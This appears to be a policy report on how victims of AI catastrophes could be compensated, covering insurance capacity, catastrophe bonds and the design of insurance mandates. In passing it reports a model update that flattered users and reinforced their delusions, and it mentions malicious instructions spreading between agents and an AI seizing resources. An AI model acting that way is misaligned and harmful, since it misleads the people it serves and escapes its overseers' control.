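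Backstops could also make accidents more likely. A possible government rescue limits a company's losses and so weakens its reasons to be careful, which Trout calls "charity hazard". But a company can expect a rescue even if no law promises one. Neither TEPCO before 2011 nor AIG before 2008 had a guarantee of state financing, but both received it. If a government is likely to pay anyway, a backstop at least lets it set conditions and charge for the risk beforehand.

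Governments don't always pay, though. Many asbestos victims received a quarter or less of the value the trusts assigned to their claims, and a bill to create a $140 billion national compensation fund failed in the US Senate in 2006, even though companies and insurers would have paid for it. A government is more likely to step in when a disaster is sudden and visible, or when the failed company supplies something essential. Victims of many small AI failures spread over several years might be treated more like asbestos victims than like Fukushima evacuees.

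There is a good case for charging in advance, but the government would have to set a price. Suppose it agrees to cover losses between $10 billion and $50 billion, and assume for simplicity that any accident with losses above $10 billion uses the full $40 billion. The expected cost is $40 million a year if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 1,000, and $400 million if it is 1 in 100. Nobody can say which is closer for AI, and developers would presumably argue for the lower figure. The federal government's long failure to raise its minimum bonds for oil wells suggests that companies often win such arguments.

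Even a charge that proved far too low would raise some money before a disaster. Pool Re has built its reserves from premiums insurers paid in advance. The US terrorism programme charges nothing until after an attack, so it has no reserves after more than 20 years.

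## How much AI catastrophe risk could private capital carry?

Governments set up most of these schemes because private insurers would not sell enough cover, and AI developers may face the same problem. Trout thinks a few large insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, but does not expect them to offer much more than $500 million. The $10 billion award in the first section's worked example is 20 times that amount.

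### What the capacity estimates measure

Trout's $500 million estimate comes from conversations with insurers. Even for smaller amounts, insurers would charge about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount, though coverage for very large and complicated risks can cost ten times more.

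Companies can buy far more cover for familiar risks than for AI. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several policies. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Insuring an AI developer for that much would take 400 insurers at $50 million each, the top limit for AI policies today, or about 124 at $161 million each, the average insurer's share of the World Trade Center cover.

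US property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of capital in 2023, according to the regulators' report that Trout cites. But that money also backs the insurance on American homes, cars and factories. Trout estimates the total cover under all these policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion, by dividing yearly premiums of about $0.9 trillion by an assumed price of 2 to 3 percent of the cover. Trout also guesses that the total is no more than about ten times the capital, which is well below this rough estimate. If every insurer committed 1 percent of its capital to AI catastrophes, together they would provide about $11 billion.

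Trout and colleagues estimate capacity by the total damage from a disaster rather than the cover one company can buy. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

| What the estimate measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe cover that insurers might sell one AI developer | Up to about $500 million |
| The most that any one company can insure, for familiar risks | About $20 billion |
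| Total damage above which private AI cover almost disappears | About $50 billion |
| Capital of US property and casualty insurers in 2023, for all risks | About $1.1 trillion |

Even the $20 billion ceiling is now small relative to the richest developers' own funds. When Trout wrote in December 2025, a liability of that size looked likely to bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which was then listed at a valuation of about $60 billion. By June 2026, $20 billion of insurance would have added only 15 percent to Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. The same insurance would add 50 percent to the funds of a developer with $40 billion left.

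### Three tests that generative AI fails

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI, and Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, summarised the results. Three problems stood out:

- **The largest possible loss is too big.** An insurer has to be able to afford the worst case. Faulty code from an AI model could disrupt many services at once, and errors in a widely used medical system could injure patients at many hospitals.
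- **The average loss is high and hard to estimate.** Claims could involve anything from a wrong diagnosis to a copyright dispute, and insurers have few past claims to learn from.
- **The customer knows much more than the insurer.** AI companies keep their models and data secret, so insurers struggle to check how safe they are. The companies most worried about an accident may also be the keenest to buy insurance.

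CSIS lists the frequency of losses, rather than their average size, as a failure, but the Geneva Association expects enough claims in the medium term for insurers to estimate frequency. The Association calls its own ratings subjective, and they mainly concern businesses that use generative AI. Some of the problems are worse for frontier developers. For example, insurers like to have thousands of similar customers so that bad years for a few don't matter much, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

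Insurers may also misjudge their existing customers. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing AI agents. The gap is large, but it doesn't prove the underwriters wrong, because the surveys covered different people.

The technology also changes while a policy is in force. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so the model an insurer covers at the end of the year could be very different from the one it tested at the start.

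Trout is less worried about pricing, because insurers have priced rare disasters before with very little data. The premiums they charged nuclear plants around 1980 implied a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned study had put it at once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers checked the record of actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

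The nuclear example suggests that insurers can learn to price a catastrophic risk and still be unwilling to commit much capital to it. After inflation, American nuclear insurers offer little more cover than they did in 1957, even though the business has been profitable and they have learned a lot about reactors.

Trout also accepts that insurers do badly with risks they haven't thought about, such as terrorism before September 11. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Developers and safety researchers have published many warnings about AI, so insurers know about some of the possible disasters, but the first to happen may be one they haven't considered.

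### Why a shared model needs so much more capital

Suppose insurers sell $50 million policies to 1,000 businesses that use AI. Each policy has a 1 percent chance of a total loss every year, so the insurers expect to pay $500 million a year. They also need enough money for bad years. European rules are designed so that an insurer survives 99.5 percent of years, and the table shows how much money that would take.

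| What causes the losses | Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years |
|---|---|
| Each business has its own, unrelated failures | About $950 million |
| The businesses use three models, which fail separately | $20 billion |
| All the businesses use one model | $50 billion |

In the first case, about ten businesses have a loss in a typical year, and more than 19 do so less than once in 200 years, so the insurers need $950 million to cover 19 losses. In the last case, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 1,000 businesses lose $50 million each, and otherwise none has a loss. That chance is twice what the standard allows, so the insurers need the full $50 billion.

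The middle case assumes that 400 businesses use the most popular model and 300 use each of the other two. Insurers then need enough money to cover a failure of the most popular model, because two models would fail in the same year only about three times in 10,000 years. Spreading customers across three developers greatly reduces the amount insurers need, but it is still 21 times what they would need if the failures were unrelated.

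Holding more capital makes insurance more expensive, even when expected losses are the same. Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return on the money they put at risk, and insurers earn nothing on their investments. If losses are unrelated, each policy has to cost about $541,000, or 1.1 percent of its limit. If everyone uses one model, each has to cost $5 million, or 10 percent of its limit. That is nine times as much, and it is the top of the price range Trout heard from insurers. In the survey that Jia and colleagues describe, more than two-thirds of businesses would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for AI cover, but 10 percent is far less than a ninefold increase.

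A solvency standard can also fail to cover the worst disaster. Suppose each business has a 0.9 percent chance of its own failure, plus a 0.1 percent chance that a single fault hits all of them. Each policy is about as risky as before, but the shared fault is too rare to affect the 99.5 percent standard. Insurers could therefore meet the standard with about $900 million, and if the shared fault occurred, they would be about $49 billion short.

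Real markets lie somewhere between these cases. As described earlier, three developers supply most business AI, and one change to a model can reach all its users almost at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after finding that it flattered users and reinforced some of their delusions. CSIS compares the failure of a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic.

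Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several kinds of models with different weaknesses, and that many applications can switch to another company's model if one stops working. This should limit the losses from an outage, but it would help much less if a business's AI agent had already deleted its records or sent its money to strangers.

Businesses that use different models can still suffer losses at the same time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on. A malicious instruction could also spread from one agent to another, as researchers have shown in tests. A single court ruling could widen liability for every AI company. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected legal changes for the near-collapse of US liability insurance in the 1980s.

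The Geneva Association warns that one failure might also lead to claims on several kinds of policies. An insurer that limits its AI risk to $50 million under cyber insurance could still owe more on the same customer's liability and property policies.

### An AI disaster could hurt insurers' investments

Insurers' investments could lose value just when the insurers need money, as AIG's did in 2008. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns in the years after ChatGPT's launch. Even an insurer that had sold no AI cover would lose money if those companies' shares crashed.

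An insurer with $10 billion of capital and $4 billion invested in shares would have $7 billion of capital left after paying $3 billion of AI claims. If the accident also halved the value of those shares, it would have only $5 billion. Insurers keep much of their money in bonds, which would reduce the loss, but this insurer would also be trying to raise new capital while investors were nervous.

Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. Much of that loss would come from businesses abandoning AI, investors pulling out and insurers withdrawing cover. Liability insurance would pay for little of it, since people who lose their jobs in a recession rarely have anyone to sue.

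### Could bond investors carry more of the risk?

Pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have far more money than insurers do. A catastrophe bond lets them take on some disaster risk in return for a high rate of interest. Reti and Weil proposed bonds for AI disasters in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A bond would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors buy the bond from it.
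2. The entity keeps the investors' money as collateral, usually in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. If none happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

Under this arrangement, the cash for victims is already set aside, as in a trust, and comes from outside the developer, as with a good surety bond. An insurer's failure can't stop the payment. But the contract should send the money to victims or a fund for them, so that a bankrupt developer's other creditors can't claim it.

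The contract also has to define the disaster. AI Frontiers discusses three possible triggers:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem for victims |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Closely matches what the developer owes | They may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources | Quick | They get nothing if the disaster takes another form |
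| Total AI losses across the industry passing a set level | Nobody has to decide which developer was to blame | A serious accident may be too small to count |

AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two. A measurable event would quickly move the collateral into a separate account to protect it, but victims would have to wait for a court to confirm that the developer was liable before receiving any of it.

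The proposed coupon is 10 to 14 percent a year. AI Frontiers assumes that investors will lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year, as they would with a 1 in 50 annual chance of losing everything. Investors also want extra payment for taking the risk. On existing catastrophe bonds, this is usually two to five times the expected loss. The proposal uses four to six times for AI because the risk is new, so the coupon ranges from 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% to 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%.

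The coupon depends heavily on the 2 percent expected loss, which AI Frontiers calls highly uncertain. If investors put the expected loss at 4 percent, the same formula would give a coupon of 20 to 28 percent.

The first bonds would be small. AI Frontiers assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would support about $350 million of collateral at a 14 percent coupon, or $500 million at 10 percent. The collateral would average $70 million to $100 million per developer, at most 1 percent of a $10 billion award.

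According to AI Frontiers, government mandates could help the market grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same coupons, the five developers would together have to pay $300 million to $700 million a year. The largest could easily afford an equal share of even $700 million, since $140 million is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The assumed $10 million each therefore reflects what developers might choose to spend more than what they can afford, and by Shavell's argument they have little reason to spend more.

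Finding enough investors could be harder. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster big enough to trigger a bond would probably also push down AI shares, so investors could lose on both at once. AI Frontiers suggests that some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that costs money, and they might demand a higher coupon to cover it.

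Investors would also need to know how dangerous each developer's models were. The proposal includes an independent safety index that would raise the coupon for riskier developers, and it would require audits and public reporting. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bond market can price the risk correctly without this kind of costly work. Companies already sell catastrophe bonds for cyber risk, but these provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

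AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell AI bonds at a plausible price would be a useful warning that the danger was greater than developers or regulators thought. But the bonds might also fail to sell just because investors didn't understand them. In either case, victims of a later disaster would have no bond to collect from.

### What cyber insurance has paid

Optimists about AI cover usually cite cyber insurance as the precedent, and it has generally been profitable. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3.1 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet claims were only 32.4 percent of cyber premiums that year. In 2024 a fault at the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no big rise in prices. Trout concludes that insurers have priced large cyber losses fairly well overall.

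The NotPetya evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly half of the attack's insured losses came from Merck's claim, which was made under property policies and so would not appear in cyber insurers' results.

Cyber insurance claims and prices jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout largely blames the pandemic, which moved millions of people to working from home before their employers had secured the new systems. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the damage by insisting earlier on basic precautions, such as a second login step. Insurers had not predicted the shock, but claims and prices later returned to their earlier levels.

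But the profits came partly from exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured business's losses from an average breach. Across the economy, it covers 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses.

The CrowdStrike failure shows how small the insured share of losses from a widespread accident can be. Trout and colleagues put the total US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. If they were $20 billion, insurers paid between 2 and 7.5 percent of them, even assuming all the insured losses were American. The 2020 attack on customers of the software company SolarWinds was also largely uninsured.

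Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and insurers still pass about half of the premiums to reinsurers. Trout and colleagues hope AI insurance can develop faster. They think some businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, with several insurers each providing a layer, but only if the industry shares data on accidents, agrees on safety standards and learns to test AI systems itself. Many contributors to their report work for insurers, brokers or AI companies that would benefit from such a market, but they also openly acknowledge that it is far off.

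### Are fears about insurability exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that many existing policies cover AI without mentioning it, and that insurers will gradually sell more policies that cover it by name, as they did with cyber risk. They also want courts to consider different kinds of harm separately. For example, a problem with insuring AI copyright claims need not make injuries uninsurable.

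Private insurers can probably cover most everyday AI claims. If a business's chatbot gives a customer bad advice and the customer loses $200,000, the claim looks much like thousands that insurers already handle, and one payment won't threaten an insurer's solvency. Separating the kinds of harm would also help insurers price them. The main reason for doubt is that insurers are now adding AI exclusions to the policies that provide much of today's cover. However, cyber insurance grew after insurers excluded cyber risks from older policies, and AI insurance may do the same.

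The cyber comparison gives much less reason for optimism about catastrophes. Abraham and Sharkey describe cyber insurance as a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, while Trout and colleagues put premiums worldwide at about $16 billion. On either figure, a single $20 billion claim would exceed a year's premiums. The largest insured cyber loss described above, from NotPetya, was roughly $3 billion and was shared by many insurers.

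Trout and colleagues are pessimistic mainly about insuring AI disasters above $50 billion. They agree that insurers can cover many smaller losses, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. A faulty customer service agent may be easy to insure while an AI-assisted biological attack is practically uninsurable, even if both involve the same model.

Private capital's capacity is most uncertain between about $500 million, where Trout expects insurers to stop selling cover to a developer, and the $20 billion of cover that companies can buy for familiar risks. More data and better testing could raise the limit for AI developers part of the way towards $20 billion, but wouldn't increase the number of developers sharing the risk. To cover catastrophes that developers cause, Trout and colleagues look mainly to a mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government money, rather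 than to ordinary insurers.

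## What must an insurance mandate say for money to reach victims?

A legislature can decide what a compulsory policy must contain, though it can't make insurers willing to carry more AI risk. In 1927, Massachusetts became the first US state to require drivers to carry liability insurance, and every other state except New Hampshire followed, according to CSIS. Governments have since written similar rules for trucks, oil tankers and driverless cars. Each of these mandates has a weakness that an AI mandate could accidentally copy.

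### Forty years at $750,000

Since January 1985, US companies that carry ordinary freight between states for hire have needed at least $750,000 of liability cover for most trucks, and that minimum has never risen. The federal trucking regulator, FMCSA (2026), calculates that it would have reached about $2.2 million by 2024 if it had kept up with general inflation, or $3.7 million with medical prices. If a truck injures three people who each lose $1 million, a minimum policy covers a quarter of their losses, while one that had kept up with medical prices would cover them in full.

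The $750,000 minimum appears to be enough for most crashes, but it could leave much of the total money owed uninsured. A government study in 2013 estimated that fewer than 1 percent of truck and bus crashes did more damage than the required insurance would cover. The Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that wants higher minimums, looked at 8,692 settlements from 2005 to 2011 and found that if every company had carried only $750,000, 42 percent of the money they owed would have been uninsured.

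Both figures can be right. Suppose 99 crashes cost $20,000 each and one costs $2.75 million. Only one crash in 100 exceeds the $750,000 minimum, yet the uninsured $2 million is 42 percent of total losses. FMCSA hasn't checked the Alliance's data, which is also old. AI losses would probably be even more concentrated in a few large claims, so a mandate could cover nearly every AI claim in full and still leave most of the losses unpaid.

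The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) asked the public in 2014 whether to raise the minimum insurance requirement and received almost 2,200 comments. It gave up in 2017 because it couldn't find out how often claims exceeded policy limits or what higher limits would cost. Before raising the minimum for freight companies, it must also consider whether insurers could provide the extra cover. It is not preparing an increase. A House bill would raise the minimum to $5 million and index it to inflation, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, but Congress has not enacted it.

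An AI law should therefore make insurers report their claims and prices to the regulator, and should raise the minimum automatically so that nobody has to argue for each increase. Revenue or the number of users would track the possible harm better than inflation would. At the 4.2 percent average rise in US medical prices since 1985, a $1 billion minimum would reach only $1.23 billion after five years, while Anthropic's cash and investments grew more than sixfold in six months.

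### A form that overrides the policy

Trucking victims have an unusually strong claim to their $750,000. Most interstate trucking companies add a federal form called the MCS-90 to their insurance policies. The form requires the insurer to pay a final judgment up to the required amount, regardless of the policy's conditions, any breach of them, or the trucking company's bankruptcy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described this as a suretyship, because the insurer has to pay even for a loss that the policy excludes. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the trucking company.

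A similar form for AI would override many objections that insurers could raise to a developer's claim. If the developer had wrongly described its test systems as isolated, or reported the claim late, the insurer would still have to pay the victims and could then seek repayment from the developer. US reactor owners already give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, but the MCS-90 goes further in one respect, because it binds the insurer.

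The form could also prevent a repeat of the Meta dispute, in which proof of negligence was not enough to trigger the insurance. The Tenth Circuit (2009) explains that the MCS-90 requires the insurer to pay any final judgment for negligence in using the vehicle. With comparable wording, an insurer would have to pay if a jury found that a developer had negligently released a dangerous model, even if the release itself was deliberate.

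The MCS-90 doesn't cover the trucking company's employees. It also requires a final judgment, so an AI version, like an AI surety bond, would need to cover claims that a bankruptcy court approves.

Making an AI developer's insurer pay victims for losses it never agreed to cover, and then recover the money from the developer, would also be much more expensive than the same rule is in trucking. A truck insurer can afford to pay an occasional $750,000 claim on those terms. An insurer that might have to pay $300 million would worry about whether the developer could repay it, and would probably ask for collateral, as sureties do.

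### The Prestige and its insurer

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Its insurer, the London P&I Club, is a mutual, the kind of insurer Trout favours for AI developers. The club paid one part of the claims under an international treaty, but has spent more than a decade resisting another part nearly 40 times larger.

An international treaty makes tanker owners liable for oil pollution without proof of fault and requires them to carry insurance for it, according to IOPC Funds (2026). Victims can sue the owner's insurer directly. The insurer can't use the policy's conditions against them, but it can refuse to pay if the owner caused the pollution through wilful misconduct. The IOPC Funds, intergovernmental bodies financed by companies that receive oil by sea, provide a second layer of compensation.

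In exchange, the treaty limits what the insurer owes. For a ship the size of the *Prestige*, the limit was €22.8 million, and the club paid that amount into a Spanish court. The international fund paid another €147.9 million. Spain's Supreme Court put the total damage at €1.44 billion, including €554 million for environmental and moral damage that the fund doesn't cover. Claimants in the Spanish case were due 15.22 percent of their eligible losses, according to IOPC Funds (2022).

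The club's policy had a limit of $1 billion, and the Spanish courts held it liable up to that amount. This larger claim relied on Spanish criminal law instead of the treaty, so the English courts treated it as a claim under the insurance contract. The contract required arbitration in London. It also had a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the club owed nothing until the shipowner had paid the victims in full from its own money. The dispute then went as follows:

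- **2013:** A London arbitrator decided that Spain had to arbitrate and that the club owed it nothing, because the owner hadn't paid.
- **2019:** A Spanish court issued an order for about €855 million against the club.
- **2022:** The EU's top court ruled that the London arbitration could not block recognition of the Spanish judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022).
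- **2024:** English judges refused to enforce the judgment anyway. The Court of Appeal's *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024) explains that enforcement would have breached the "pay to be paid" clause.
- **2025:** The UK Supreme Court found that it had no power to hear a further appeal by Spain.
- **2026:** In October the same court ruled that Spain and France had broken the arbitration clause by suing in Spain and owed the club damages.

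Those damages include the club's past legal costs. If a court in another country makes the club pay the Spanish judgment, the states must pay the club the same amount, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Full Steam Ahead* (2026). After almost 24 years, Spain has collected nothing on the €855 million and owes money to the insurer it sued.

The club has a reasonable defence. It had paid the treaty amount, and Spain was claiming far more under the insurance contract while ignoring its terms. The Court of Appeal thought the outcome was just. But a "pay to be paid" clause makes a policy useless to victims when the policyholder can't pay them, which is when they need it. If a developer with a $300 million policy goes bankrupt owing $10 billion, it can't pay the victims first, so the insurer owes them nothing. A 2010 UK law overrides these clauses in most insurance, but in marine insurance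 only for death and injury claims.

A mandate has to do more than let victims sue the insurer directly, because Spanish law had already given them that right. The Legal 500's *The Prestige* (2026) explains that a victim who relies on the insurance contract must also accept its arbitration clause, so the right to sue has to come from the statute instead. The insurer should also have to accept lawsuits in the victims' own courts and keep assets in that country. Otherwise, a Brazilian hospital harmed by an American developer's model could win at home and then spend years trying to collect from an insurer in Bermuda.

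### Who gets paid first?

Letting victims sue an insurer directly can also set them racing to collect before the policy runs out. The French insurance code gives victims a direct claim on the liability insurer and forbids it to pay the money to anyone else until they have received what it owes them, according to French Business Law's *Article L124-3 of the French Insurance Code*. This keeps a bankrupt company's other creditors away from the policy, but it doesn't settle how thousands of victims should share a limit that is too small for all of them. That sharing problem is why the judge in the Lac-Mégantic case refused to let people sue the railway's insurer separately.

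The tanker fund pays all claimants the same percentage of their losses, so they don't have to race to be paid first. After the *Prestige* spill, the French government also agreed to be paid last, which let the fund pay private claimants in France 30 percent of their losses, about twice the rate in the Spanish case. At Lac-Mégantic, governments did not wait, and they received nearly half of the settlement. An AI mandate could require governments to wait until private claimants have been paid.

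Spain also let victims avoid the wait for payment by claiming from its finance ministry, according to Consorseguros. That leaves taxpayers to pursue the insurer.

### Insurers that disappear

Tanker rules require a certificate of insurance, but a certificate is only as good as the insurer behind it. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, an account of a November 2025 meeting, describes several that failed:

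| Ship | What happened to the insurance | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Alfa I*, Greece, 2012 | The insurer lost its licence in 2018 and went into liquidation | The international fund, which paid the main clean-up contractor €12 million |
| *Nesa R3*, Oman, 2013 | The owner and the insurer both refused to pay | The international fund, which expects to recover little or nothing |
| *Amnah*, Türkiye, 2024 | The insurer's website confirmed the policy, but the insurer then denied it | The port operator, which removed the wreck at its own expense |

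The fund is trying to recover €5.26 million from the *Alfa I* insurer. Thirteen years after the spill, the liquidator had found buyers for two of the insurer's buildings, for a combined €575,000 or so. The *Amnah* was a container ship, so the tanker fund did not cover it and there was no second payer.

Türkiye now requires insurers of foreign ships to show that they have reinsurance, a credit rating and a local representative. At an international meeting, it asked other governments to share their lists of reliable insurers. Some delegates worried that an official list would go out of date or make weak insurers look respectable. An AI regulator would have an easier job because it would need to check the insurers of only a few large developers.

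A regulator would still have to check what assets a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, held. Freight brokers, the middlemen who hire trucks for customers, must have a bond or trust of $75,000. Since January 2026, the assets must be readily available, and loan and finance companies can no longer act as trustees. A surety or trustee must also tell the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration if a broker becomes insolvent. A comparable rule for an AI developer's captive would exclude shares in the developer, because they would be worth least when victims claimed.

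### Companies with no insurance at all

A mandate also has to deal with companies that ignore it. By industry estimates, about one US driver in seven is uninsured, and many have too little money to be worth suing. An estimated 600 to 1,100 "shadow fleet" tankers avoid sanctions and often lack reliable insurance.

European countries have bodies that compensate people hit by uninsured vehicles, usually with money from insured drivers. Some of these bodies used to make victims prove first that the driver couldn't or wouldn't pay. A 1990 EU directive, which Lexploria reproduces, stopped this on the ground that the compensation body was better placed than the victim to pursue the driver. In France, some motor victims can take their claim to a compensation body if the insurer hasn't sent a reasoned reply within three months, according to French Business Law's *Article L424-2 of the French Insurance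 Code*.

A deadline like that would help AI victims, who might otherwise wait while several insurers argued over whose policy applied. But a compensation body for AI couldn't spread its costs as thinly as motor funds, which divide the cost of uninsured drivers among millions of insured ones. If one of five AI developers had no insurance and caused $10 billion of harm, the other four would owe $2.5 billion each.

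### California's $5 million for driverless cars

Of existing mandates, California's rule for driverless cars is the closest to one for AI developers. Before a company tests or deploys the cars on public roads, it must show that it can pay $5 million in judgments, using insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The amount doesn't grow with the number of cars.

A single injury has already cost more than the required $5 million. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another driver had just knocked down, and dragged her along the road. Cruise reportedly agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors controlled Cruise and backed it financially. A start-up with only the required $5 million might have left her $3 million to $7 million short, and there would have been nothing left for a second victim.

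Letting rich companies insure themselves does little harm when the required amount is $5 million, since Alphabet or General Motors will almost certainly have it. If a legislature allowed self-insurance in an AI law that required $5 billion, it would recreate the coal industry's self-bonds, which are backed only by the company's own finances.

### Cancelled policies and closed companies

eCFR's *§ 387.15 Forms*, a federal rule, keeps a trucking company's insurance in force until the insurer or the company cancels it with 35 days' notice. The notice gives the company time to find another insurer or take its trucks off the road. A developer could likewise switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded or stolen. The insurer should therefore stay liable for models released before the cancellation, much as a coal surety stays liable for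 land already mined.

Trucking companies with high crash rates are also more likely to close, according to a 2019 study cited by FMCSA. Truck insurance usually covers any crash during the policy year, even if the victim sues after the company has closed. AI developers may instead have claims-made policies, which would pay nothing to people who claimed after the developer had closed.

Insurers sell "tail" cover for claims made after a policy ends. Retiring doctors often pay about twice their annual premium for it. A tail for a $300 million AI policy would cost $36 million to $60 million at the same ratio and the prices Trout heard from insurers. A failing developer wouldn't have the money or any reason to spend it. The law would have to make developers pay for the tail in advance, and the tail would have to cover injuries that happen after the developer closes if the release or theft happened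 before then.

### What each clause costs

| Clause | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum that rises automatically | The cover becomes trivial, as in trucking | Premiums rise, and the minimum may outgrow what insurers will sell |
| No exclusions for major AI harms | The policy covers AI but not the disaster that happens | Insurers need capital for failures that hit many customers at once |
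| Direct action in the victims' own courts, with shared payment | Foreign lawsuits, or a race for the money | Insurers face more lawsuits, and early claimants wait longer |
| No policy defences against victims | A false application, late report or "pay to be paid" clause defeats the claim | The insurer may want collateral from the developer |
| Notice before cancellation | Cover ends before the regulator can act | The insurer is stuck for weeks with a customer it no longer trusts |
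| Cover after the company closes | Late victims find that the policy has ended | A large payment in advance |
| Solvency standards | The insurer fails or was never real | Fewer insurers qualify |

Insurers would probably resist the ban on exclusions most. Truck insurers can accept the MCS-90 partly because one crash doesn't cause a thousand others. An insurer that couldn't exclude the failure of a widely used model might leave the market. Even the tanker treaty excuses shipowners from paying for pollution caused by war.

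A cheaper policy isn't necessarily better value for victims. Suppose that every year there is a 2 percent chance of an ordinary AI disaster and a 1 percent chance of one that insurers would like to exclude, and that each would use up the whole policy. If insurers charge twice the expected payout, $18 million a year buys either of these:

- **A $450 million policy with the exclusion**, which pays an average of $9 million a year (2 percent of $450 million).
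- **A $300 million policy without it**, which also pays an average of $9 million a year (3 percent of $300 million).

The first policy has the higher limit. But if the disasters it excludes are the ones most likely to bankrupt the developer, victims should prefer the second, because after other disasters they could probably collect the difference from the developer.

Existing mandates tend to give victims strong rights, but only to small sums. The MCS-90 overrides almost everything in the policy, but only up to the federal minimum. Under the tanker treaty, the insurer paid €22.8 million, but the same insurer has so far kept Spain from collecting €855 million. A legislature could follow that pattern by applying strict terms to the first few hundred million dollars of AI cover, roughly the amount Trout thinks insurers would sell, and leaving larger policies on ordinary terms.

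Keeping the required coverage low doesn't guarantee cheap insurance. Average US truck premiums rose from 7.4 cents a mile in 2015 to 10.2 cents in 2024, even though the required minimum didn't change. The number of jury awards above $1 million had risen from 79 between 2005 and 2011 to 265 between 2012 and 2019.

If no insurer will sell the required policy, the mandate becomes a ban. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies used this effect in 2012 to make Iran's oil exports fall sharply. They cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured. Some people would welcome a mandate that stopped frontier AI development in the same way, but regulators often give way instead, as Wyoming did when it let a coal company keep mining without a valid guarantee.

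A legislature can decide beforehand what it will accept when a developer can't buy all the insurance a mandate requires. If the mandate required $1 billion of cover, the developer might insure $400 million and put the other $600 million in a trust or back it with a bank's letter of credit. Anthropic could have set aside $600 million in June 2026, when that was less than half a percent of its cash and investments. A start-up with $20 million in the bank could not. It would need a smaller requirement or a richer guarantor, or it would have to go into a different business.

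## What would each AI proposal pay after a billion-dollar, $20 billion or trillion-dollar loss?

No US law in force in December 2026 appears to require a frontier AI developer to carry liability insurance or post a bond. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists Illinois and New York among the states with new rules for AI developers. But those rules cover things such as safety plans and incident reports, and a developer can comply without showing that it could pay for an accident. California's $5 million requirement for driverless cars doesn't apply to general-purpose models.

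The main bills proposed in autumn 2026 would leave much the same gap. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would need an amendment to tie those audits to compulsory insurance, according to Weil (2026) in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

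Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the duties the bill would place on developers, which include testing models and publishing safety plans but not carrying insurance. If the judge acted too late, victims would have no more money to claim on than they do now.

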